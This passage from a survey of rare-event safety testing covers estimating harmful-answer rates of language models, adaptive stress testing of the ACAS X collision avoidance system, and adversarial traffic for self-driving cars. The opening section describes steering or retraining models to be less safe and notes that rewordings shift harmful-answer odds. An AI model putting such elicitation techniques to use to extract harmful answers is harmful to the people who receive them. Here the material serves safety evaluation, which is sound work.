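Estimating how often a language model answers a question harmfully is also a rare-event problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions up to 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their single most predictable answer, each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With repeated sampling, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. As with the humanoid agents, the smaller test couldn't rank the two models.

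To estimate these probabilities efficiently, Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. A language model calculates the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next, so the tester can compute the weight exactly. Ideally, the tester would sample only harmful answers, in proportion to how often the original model writes them. This rule doesn't need the square root, because the text alone determines whether an answer is harmful.

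The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless-looking rewording of a question sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording may not hold for another. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on a second language model that makes mistakes when judging harmfulness.

For still rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) retrain the model's weights to make the event more likely. Their method needs no examples of the event to start. They mostly tested it on whether a particular token appears in the output, because they could calculate the true probability separately. For probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with retraining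 included. The models were small, and the events were not real safety failures. With 128 samples, about one estimate in twenty was still off by a factor of 16 or more.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly edits a text and accepts or rejects each edit. The method never produced the events with probabilities below about 10^−5.

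Yang and colleagues also explain why a tester can't detect the danger in the worked example from the weights alone. If the retrained model rarely produces one kind of failure, the sample will probably miss that kind, and the weights of the failures that do appear may look stable.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a modified one. They generate many answers at once, and at intervals they copy some of the more promising partial answers and drop some of the common ones, adjusting the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. In a test on toxic stories written by a small model, the best versions of the method were only about twice as efficient as random sampling. But when the researchers widened the definition of toxicity after sampling, the new method's estimates stayed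 within 15%. The method of Angell and colleagues, reusing the old samples, gave an estimate 58% too low, although it had been only 3% off under the original definition. A tester could build a new unsafe model for the wider definition, but would first have to realise that the old one no longer covered it.

Multilevel splitting, an older alternative, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a million becomes six steps that each succeed one time in ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this to the internal activations of small language models to estimate how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. A third method usually gave an answer but tended to overestimate.

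Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates counted the same, splitting did better in two of their three models and about equally well in the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the method that overestimates could do better. A developer deciding whether a dangerous failure is rare enough to release a model may reasonably prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

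## Stress tests of an aircraft collision avoidance system during its development

Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods that Warner and colleagues tried on the self-driving truck, was first used on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) successor to the system that airliners have carried since the 1990s. A team from NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and several universities searched prototypes for situations in which aircraft would nearly collide. It reported its results to the developers while they could still change the design.

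The learning program that tested ACAS X, which is not a neural network, required no information about how the system works. Its results became part of a real certification effort.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Collision avoidance systems are the last safeguard when flight planning and air traffic control fail to keep two aircraft apart. They mostly act in the final minute before a possible collision. Their most urgent alert, called a resolution advisory, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.

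The older system, TCAS, projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 62-fold when both aircraft carry it and their pilots follow its instructions. However, TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and even small changes to its rules require extensive analysis.

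ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table. The table describes each situation by quantities such as the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds and the time left until the aircraft are close horizontally. It lists a penalty score for every possible advisory, and ACAS X issues the one with the lowest score. The developers computed these scores by working backwards from collisions, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or changing the advice. Nobody chose the individual entries by hand, so testers have to search for bad advice, much as they would with a trained policy. Researchers have since explored compressing the table into a neural network.

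No collision avoidance system can prevent every collision, because pilots take seconds to respond, sensors are imprecise, and pilots would stop trusting a system that warned of every conceivable danger. The testers therefore wanted to know how the remaining failures happen. They counted a run as a failure if it contained a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

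### Searching for the most likely failure

An adversary with no limits could simply make one aircraft dive at another at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely scenario that ends in a failure:

maximise Π *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the last state is a failure.

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at step *t*, and *x*ₜ is the random disturbance at that step. In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances are the pilots' own changes of speed, climb rate and heading. The probabilities of these changes come from a statistical model that earlier researchers fitted to radar records of US air traffic.

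The adversary learns from a reward with three parts:

- At every step before the end, it receives log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a constant, *R*_E, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −*d*, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so a higher total means a more likely scenario. Suppose *R*_E is 0 and the adversary has tried three scenarios:

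| Scenario | Outcome | Sum of the logarithms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closest approach 700 feet | −20 | −720 |
| B | Near collision | −45 | −45 |
| C | Near collision | −38 | −38 |

Scenario A is the most likely but scores worst because nothing went wrong. C scores higher than B because it is about 1,100 times as likely (*e*^7). The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is, so after finding a near collision, the adversary searches only for more likely ones.

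The miss distance is the graded score that guides the search. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, started with a reward of minus infinity for every run that ended safely, but this left the adversary sampling largely at random. Distance is still an imperfect guide, because two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same altitude count as a failure, while two aircraft 150 feet apart, one directly above the other, do not.

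### Testing a sealed program through its random seed

The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program. The testers could reset it and move it forward one step at a time, but could not read or restore its memory. This complicates the use of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that KataGo also uses, because the search has to return to earlier moments and try something different.

Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the adversary control only the simulator's random seed. A computer produces its "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed sets the formula's starting point, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. Each step of the test works as follows:

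1. The adversary picks a seed.
2. The simulator uses the seed to draw the pilots' next manoeuvres, then moves the aircraft and ACAS X forward.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of those manoeuvres, the miss distance, and whether a near collision has occurred.
4. To return to an earlier moment, the adversary resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led there.

The finished test case is a list of at most 50 seeds. A developer can replay it and watch the same near collision.

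This needs almost no access to the system under test, but the simulator must draw all its randomness from the seed and report how likely each disturbance was. The search also loses some efficiency because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated manoeuvres. If seed 41 makes an aircraft turn slightly too late, seed 42 will not make it turn slightly earlier. The adversary can only record which seeds worked and try others. To avoid trying each seed only once, it limits how many it chooses from at any moment to about 0.5 × *N*^0.85 after *N* visits, or about 25 seeds after 100 visits.

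### Encounters between two aircraft

The researchers searched for near collisions in 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried ACAS X. They drew the starting positions for each encounter from the traffic model in a way that made conflicts likely. The adversary then tried 2,000 scenarios per encounter, with the starting positions fixed, and found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

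The adversary chose how the pilots flew, so this 18% is not a failure rate. With the same computing time on a laptop as the tree search, random sampling found no near collisions in any of 100 encounters. The tree search found more near collisions as its computing time increased.

The researchers sorted the failures by hand. Several depended on the pilot's reaction time. In one, ACAS X issued an advisory to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot took another three seconds to react, and the near collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

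In other cases, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate, which brought the two aircraft together sooner than ACAS X had estimated. Some pilots manoeuvred hard against the advice before obeying it, though ACAS X resolved most cases of this kind. In other encounters, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another that was about to pass above or below it. Most of the failures had several causes.

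Making ACAS X warn earlier could prevent some failures caused by sudden manoeuvres, but it would also cause more warnings in harmless encounters. Testers therefore need to know how likely a failure is. The model gave the 36-second scenario a likelihood of 5.3 × 10^−18. This is a probability density, so it is useful only for comparing scenarios and is not the chance that this one will happen.

### Encounters between three aircraft

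With three aircraft, the adversary found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, using 1,000 scenarios for each. The most important failure came from the way aircraft coordinate in pairs. When ACAS X advises one aircraft to climb, it sends the other a message that stops it from climbing too. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they go around it.

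In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. This can happen if A is supposed to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. All three then flew towards each other at the same vertical speed, without gaining vertical separation. One such scenario had a likelihood of 5.8 × 10^−7. The paper's other three-aircraft example, in which one aircraft was trapped between two others, was far less likely, at 1.0 × 10^−16.

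The ACAS X developers already knew about the coordination problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search found a real design flaw without any hint about where to look, but unlike the attack on KataGo, it did not reveal anything new to the developers.

### Failures of the new system that the old one avoids

A developer who replaces a trusted system also needs to know where the new one does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore built a differential version of the test. It runs two simulators, one with the new system and one with the old, and gives both the same seeds, so the pilots make the same manoeuvres until the systems give different advice.

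Let *A* be *R*_E if a system fails and −*d* if it does not. The total reward is

*A*(new) − *A*(old) + Σ (log *p*(new) + log *p*(old)).

The adversary gets the highest reward when the new system fails, the old one keeps the aircraft well apart, and both scenarios are likely. The constant *R*_E has to be large here, because otherwise the adversary could get a high reward just by finding cases in which the old system leaves the aircraft unusually far apart.

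The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with a later prototype of ACAS X and kept the ten best scenarios from each. They then swapped the two systems and repeated the search:

| System under test | Scenarios kept | Scenarios in which only this system failed | Encounters these came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X did worse than TCAS in some encounters with high vertical speeds. It produces fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it waits longer before warning pilots, and occasionally it waits too long. In one scenario, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots earlier and kept the aircraft apart, but ACAS X warned them too late.

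TCAS failed in other ways. In one scenario, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advice just as they crossed. The pilots' responses brought the aircraft closer together, TCAS reversed its advice, and the aircraft crossed twice more before the near collision. ACAS X warned slightly earlier and did not reverse its advice. The researchers think this may be because ACAS X better tracks the other aircraft's altitude, which both systems receive only in steps of 25 feet.

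The number of encounters is a better guide to relative safety than the number of scenarios (39 against 28), because scenarios from the same encounter may be near copies of each other. The encounters split 22 to 10. If the two systems were equally easy to beat, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. Random simulation provides much stronger evidence. On sets of up to 75 million encounters, ACAS X had a 17% to 54% lower probability of a near collision than TCAS. The differential search is more useful for showing developers what they give up for that improvement.

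### What the tests contributed to certification

RTCA, the US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the certification case, but they do not name any design change that resulted.

The stress tests were one part of a much larger effort. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers spent 15 months alternating between running simulations and adjusting the table. They also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, then ran a nine-month trial in ordinary operations, which showed that the traffic alert logic needed changes. Other researchers applied formal verification to simplified versions of the system, whereas the stress tests ran the actual program.

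### How much depends on the simulated pilots and traffic

The adversary searches for the most likely failure under the model, so an error in the model can change which failures it reports. Lee and colleagues point out one such error, which is that the simulated pilots never react to traffic alerts. Real pilots receive these alerts well before any instruction to climb or descend, and this makes them less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards the other aircraft. The tests therefore made such manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

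The simulated pilots also always obey an advisory after exactly five seconds, or three seconds if the advisory later changes. Real pilots sometimes respond late or not at all. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one obeyed an air traffic controller whose instructions contradicted TCAS. The adversary could not have found such a case because it did not control whether pilots obeyed.

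The fixed delay could also affect the comparison between the two systems. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots respond after five seconds, while the developers of ACAS X computed its table with a random delay. The simulated pilots therefore matched the assumption behind TCAS, which may have made TCAS look better than it would with real pilots.

The simulated sensors had no noise, so the tests provide little evidence about failures that begin with a bad measurement. The starting positions are also a weakness, because the reward doesn't account for their likelihood. In one failure of ACAS X, the researchers could not tell whether real aircraft would ever reach the starting positions. For three aircraft, the simulator placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre, and chose their speeds and altitudes uniformly from a range instead of using traffic data.

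A tester can easily improve some of this by treating pilot delays and sensor errors as further random disturbances and letting the adversary control them, provided that there are data to estimate how likely they are. Katz and colleagues note that for new kinds of aircraft there may be too little traffic data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

The simulation was also limited to encounters in which all aircraft carried the same collision avoidance system. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, although TCAS performed as intended. Katz and colleagues see the collision as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

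### Flight management software

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues worked with GE to apply the method to commercial software that was still in development. The software takes a list of waypoints and wind conditions and predicts the path the autopilot will follow. A run counted as a failure if the predicted length of a turn did not match the length calculated from its angle and radius.

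This program produces the whole path at once, so there is nothing to disturb along the way. The adversary instead built up a route from San Francisco to Los Angeles one waypoint at a time, and the program ran only when the route was complete. Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the existing navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random routes | 5 | 128 |
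| Cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The number of distinct faults matters more to a developer than the number of failing runs, so the last row is less impressive than it looks. Once the adversary had found a failure, it kept producing similar ones, and many of them came from two identical waypoints in a row. Fixing that one fault might remove most of the 4,394 failures. Random testing also took only about twice as long to find its first failure. However, some failures that only adaptive stress testing found had waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past the point where it should have ended.

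Moss and colleagues also changed the reward to favour severe failures. A run without a failure scores log *p* − *d*, and a failure scores 100 times that amount. Their *d* is negative when a run fails, and more negative for worse failures. If a failure is mild and unlikely, log *p* − *d* is negative, so multiplying it by 100 makes the failure score worse than a similar run that passes. A developer who wants to find mild failures should add a bonus instead of multiplying.

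GE usually took its test routes from the navigation database during development, and the routes sampled from that database revealed none of these failures. Whether the failures matter in flight depends on whether anyone would enter such a route and how the rest of the flight management system would handle the faulty path. The researchers reported the failures to the developers but did not test the complete system.

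### Drones and neural networks

NASA and Johns Hopkins researchers later tested a prototype of the ACAS X version for small drones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues replaced the tree search with PPO, the algorithm that Gleave and colleagues had used to train their humanoid adversaries, and found that PPO performed significantly better. They argue that the method suits independent testers because the testers don't have to guess in advance where the system is weak.

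The method also works when the system under test is a neural network. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tested a network that keeps aircraft apart in dense traffic by telling them to speed up or slow down. Their adversary controls several other aircraft on fixed routes and can change only their speed, so it is an adversarial policy in the strict sense. They assigned it different aircraft in each training run so that it wouldn't memorise one arrangement. However, they rewarded it only for getting close to other aircraft and left out the likelihood term, so it may find failures that require other pilots to behave in ways they never would.

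NASA has released its version of the tool, AdaStress, as open-source software. Agogino presented it at an FAA meeting on AI in August 2025 as suitable for black-box systems such as large neural networks (*AI Verification Tools*, 2025). Researchers have also begun to adapt the method to ships (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026).

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) builds on this work for drones with learned navigation. It also limits the adversary to sensor errors that the drone's monitors would accept. Drones often have monitors that reject implausible readings, so a physically possible error may never reach the navigation software.

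## Adversarial traffic for testing self-driving cars

When a Go program loses from a winning position, it has made a mistake. A car crash is harder to interpret, because driving is mostly cooperative and every driver relies on the others not to hit them on purpose. An adversary that controls another car can usually force a collision even with a perfect driver, for example by swerving over from the next lane at the last moment. The developer learns nothing from such a crash about how to improve the tested car.

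Tests of self-driving cars need to include other road users. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) cites earlier work that attributes more than 80% of the accidents involving automated cars in California to other vehicles' manoeuvres.

### Which crashes count against the tested car

Testers can limit what the adversary may do, weight each crash by how likely the other road users' behaviour was, or count only the crashes for which the tested car was at fault. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 experiment used none of these methods, and its adversary learned to drive into the tested car from behind at high speed. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) points out that the adversary would be at fault in a real collision of this kind, and that the tested car could hardly have avoided it.

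Fault is hard to turn into a rule that a program can check. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether running the light was correct depends on how much danger it created for other people. The paper therefore estimates how often, in normal traffic, the time left before a collision drops below a safety threshold, instead of defining correct driving.

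It is easier to measure whether a person could have avoided the crash. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for cars that cut in, using 11,701 recorded examples. For each possible test case, they calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They excluded cases that required harder braking than any driver in the data managed, and sampled the hardest remaining cases most often.

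### A lead car that makes the car behind crash

Kuutti and colleagues put their adversary in front of the tested car on a straight highway. The driver behind is normally responsible for keeping a safe distance. The adversary controlled only its acceleration. It could brake at up to 6 m/s² and had to stay within a set range of speeds, such as 17 to 30 m/s. Its reward grew as the time gap between the cars shrank.

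The researchers tested two neural networks that control a car's speed to keep it two seconds behind the car in front. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. In earlier tests with 10 simulated hours of driving, neither crashed. The imitation network looked safer because it never came closer than 24 metres to the lead car, while the reinforcement learning network came within 8 metres.

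The adversarial tests reversed this ranking. Over 50,000 episodes each, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning network 16 times. The reinforcement learning network never crashed when the adversary kept to the speeds that both networks had trained on, which suggests that a competent driver could avoid crashing within those limits. The imitation network's crashes were therefore probably due to its own driving errors.

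The failures occurred because the imitation network accelerated to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the lead car was already braking. One adversary exploited this by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down until the follower rushed towards it. Another first slowed both cars down, then sped away and braked as the follower tried to catch up. Each training run converged on one tactic, so a tester should train several adversaries.

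### A pedestrian at a crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues adapted the method used on ACAS X, which rewards an adversary for finding the most likely failure. They tested a simple rule-based driving program as it approached a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled how the pedestrians moved and added errors to the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. It received a penalty whenever a pedestrian did anything other than walk steadily in a straight line.

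When a single pedestrian started 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, the adversary caused a crash by making the pedestrian turn towards the car. The researchers blame the pedestrian for that crash. When the pedestrian started 4 metres away, walking on at a normal pace was enough to cause a crash. The driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it reacted too late. The developer could fix this by making the program take account of pedestrians beyond the kerb.

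In a third scenario, with two pedestrians, the crash was again a pedestrian's fault, so two of the three results were useless to a developer. The adversary had searched for the most likely crash, but if every possible crash from a given start requires strange behaviour, even the most likely one will be strange. Koren and colleagues conclude that the test should count only crashes that are the car's fault, which would require a formal model of blame.

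A neural-network adversary found these crashes with 2 to 1,600 times fewer simulation steps than tree search. But *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* repeated an earlier study and found that that study's learned tester did about as well as random choice. One reason was that the tester could earn high rewards from safety requirements that were almost impossible to violate.

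### Changing a few moments of ordinary traffic

These two studies found crashes but did not estimate how often they would happen. To estimate this, Feng, Yan and colleagues first simulated realistic traffic for *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). They used recordings of drivers in Michigan to work out how often people brake, accelerate or change lanes in each kind of highway situation. Each simulated driver then chose among these actions at random, with the same probabilities.

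The researchers made this traffic more dangerous by changing one vehicle's behaviour at a time, and only at critical moments. At each one-second step, they multiplied the usual probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by the chance that it would lead to a crash, then added up the products for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total became the adversary for that second. With the setting the researchers recommend, it chose its manoeuvre as an ordinary driver would half the time, and in proportion to these products the other half.

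Suppose that a nearby car has the following options:

| Manoeuvre | Usual probability | Chance of a crash | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.00025 |
| Brake hard | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.9989 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |

In the test, this moment leads to a crash about 8% of the time, compared with 0.0025% in ordinary traffic. Weighting the crashes, as in importance sampling, recovers the ordinary-traffic rate: 0.40 × 0.2 × 0.00025 + 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%.

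For a whole drive, the weight is the product

*W* = Π *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *q*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *p* is the usual probability of manoeuvre *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ and *q* is its probability in the test. At unaltered moments *p* equals *q*, so they contribute a factor of 1. If the adversary altered every vehicle at every second, the product would have thousands of factors, and a few drives with huge weights could dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues altered only about 1.6% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

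With this method, the tester doesn't have to decide who was at fault. The method weights each maneuver by how often it happens in real traffic, so a rare, reckless cut-in adds little to the crash rate. That rate includes crashes in which another car rear-ends the tested one, but so do crash statistics for human drivers.

The researchers tried the method on two simulated driving programs. To estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, they needed 500 times fewer tests than with ordinary traffic for the first program and 6,000 times fewer for the second. The second program crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests, roughly 285,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The number of tests needed fell by a much smaller factor because the crashes had very unequal weights.

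### Training only on critical moments

The 2021 method needs an estimate of how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash. The researchers calculated this from simple models of how the tested car might drive, mostly by breaking traffic down into pairs of cars. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to control the surrounding vehicles in a way that minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate. The humanoid and Go adversaries, by contrast, only had to win. An adversary that rammed the tested car at every opportunity would cause many crashes, but they would have tiny weights and add little to the estimate.

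Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects whether there will be a crash. After a crash, the algorithm adjusts the network's response to every moment of the drive, although perhaps only one lane change mattered. The irrelevant adjustments cancel out over enough drives, but over any practical number they outweigh the useful ones.

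Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain mathematically why discarding the irrelevant moments helps. Let *X* be the adjustment that one sample of driving suggests, and let *B* be the set of critical samples, which make up a fraction ρ of the total. The usual estimate of the best adjustment averages all *n* samples, while the alternative replaces the non-critical ones with zero:

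μ₁ = (1/*n*) Σ *X*ᵢ and μ₂ = (1/*n*) Σ *X*ᵢ · 1_B,

where 1_B is 1 for critical samples and 0 for the rest. If the non-critical adjustments average zero, both estimates are correct on average. If adjustments are also typically as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones, then

Var(μ₂) ≤ ρ · Var(μ₁).

If one sample in a thousand is critical, the network can learn just as well from a thousandth of the driving. The assumption about size is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

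The training program cuts the non-critical moments out of each recorded drive, joins up the rest, and passes the reward for a crash back along this shortened sequence. If a ten-minute drive contains three dangerous seconds, the network learns only from those three seconds. The critical moments must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can learn to tell them apart.

The tester still has to decide in advance which moments are critical. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that the older method relies on a stand-in model of the tested car. Like the failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues used, the stand-in may miss situations in which the real car is unsafe, which may make the estimated crash rate too low. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by combining several stand-ins and adjusting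 how much each one counts as test results come in.

### The speed-up and the test-track trials

Feng and colleagues report that, in simulation, testing with the 2023 method was about 2,000 times faster than testing with ordinary simulated traffic in one test and 100,000 times faster in another, with an overall range of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The speedup depends on the tested car. In the 2021 experiments, it was larger for the one of the two programs that crashed less often.

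The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program. They used a highway track at the American Center for Mobility and an urban track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, as Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes, so they could drive dangerously without hurting anyone. This tests how the real car brakes and steers. It provides less evidence about whether the car would detect another vehicle, because a virtual car doesn't appear in a real camera's data unless the testers add it.

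### What the method found in Autoware

The Michigan group has since built the method into an open-source tool. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, used it to estimate that Autoware crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles in simulated city traffic. Liu and colleagues, from the same group, estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate they use of 3.00 per million miles. Sun and colleagues use a lower human rate and get a ratio of about 2,000.

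Autoware crashes so often that ordinary simulation would also have worked. At 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, a tester would see 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. The speed-up matters for a car that drives about as safely as a person, because 100 crashes would then take 33 million miles.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic by running it without a self-driving car. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real figure. However, TeraSim adjusts how often dangerous events occur to match real crash statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it appears. Sun and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so their estimate leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception.

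The tests also revealed specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The researchers reported this bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped at a green light because it expected a car facing a red light to keep going.

A tester who discarded every crash that was legally another driver's fault would have missed two other problems with Autoware. It did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, and this led to several crashes at roundabouts. On another occasion, it stopped hard after a car cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. The other drivers were mainly at fault, but a more careful or more predictable driver in Autoware's place might have avoided these crashes.

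### What developers and regulators use

Liu and colleagues note that some companies have described their internal testing procedures, but the disclosures are limited and outsiders often cannot see the specific protocols, so it is hard to tell which companies use learned adversaries before a release. Engineers from the truck maker Isuzu co-wrote the TeraSim paper, so there is at least some industrial interest.

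Standards bodies have adopted scenario-based testing more readily than learned adversaries. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for testing automated cars in defined scenarios, and UL 4600 covers the broader argument that a car is safe. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that these and related standards concentrate on faults within the vehicle and do not adequately test how it interacts with traffic. They also found no systematic third-party programme for testing this interaction.

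They propose a two-part test to fill the gap. In the "Driver Licensing Test", the car must avoid every collision in a set of common scenarios, with each case run three times. The "Driving Intelligence Test" then estimates the car's crash rate in adversarial traffic. Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 licensing scenarios in simulation. It stopped for pedestrians in all 50 cases at a crosswalk but hit them in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere on the road.

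The licensing test does not need a company's cooperation. The researchers ran ten cases on a Tesla Model 3 with its Full Self-Driving software, and attached only a satellite positioning device to the car. They used robotic platforms to move a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases.

In *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Liu, 2023), the Mcity director said that a self-driving shuttle in Detroit would go through the Mcity tests before deployment. The American Center for Mobility takes a more traditional approach. It records difficult situations on Detroit's streets, such as jaywalking and blocked lanes, and recreates them on its track, according to *Data-Driven ADS Testing at ACM Showcases Real On-Road Scenarios* (Robinson, 2025). These tests are realistic because they copy real events, but they include only situations that someone has already recorded.

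Regulators who want to use any of these tests also need to know when to stop testing. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, regard this as an open question, along with how much risk remains after a car passes. In their models, neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better. Common situations matter too. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

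### Whether simulated failures happen on a real track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated tests of a self-driving car with tests on a real track. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They then repeated selected cases at the site with a real car and a dummy.

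Of eight track runs based on unsafe simulated cases, five were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulated cases, 93.3% were safe. An unsafe simulated case was therefore about nine times as likely as a safe one to be unsafe on the track, so the simulator was a useful guide to which cases to try. But with only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths, and other scenarios may behave differently.

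Some simulated failures occur only because the artificial sensor data is unrealistic. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching recordings of real driving for the same situation and checking whether the car's software fails there too. This costs much less than a track test, but it works only if the situation has been recorded, and the rarest failures are the least likely to appear in the recordings.

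Simulated drivers can also be unrealistic. In the 2023 presentation, Liu warned that this can make a car's crash rate look too low, and that a car trained in such traffic may learn to yield too aggressively. A developer can try to confirm an individual failure on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did, but a track test cannot measure how often the failure would happen in traffic. Measuring that would require the long real-world driving that the accelerated test was supposed to avoid.

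## Fuzzing and search tools for reinforcement learning agents

Tests of self-driving cars rely on detailed models of traffic, which are no use for testing drones or warehouse robots. Software engineers have a more general method called fuzzing. A fuzzer makes small random changes to a program's input and runs the program. It keeps any input that produces new behavior, changes those inputs again, and repeats. In ordinary software, new behavior usually means running code that no earlier input had reached.

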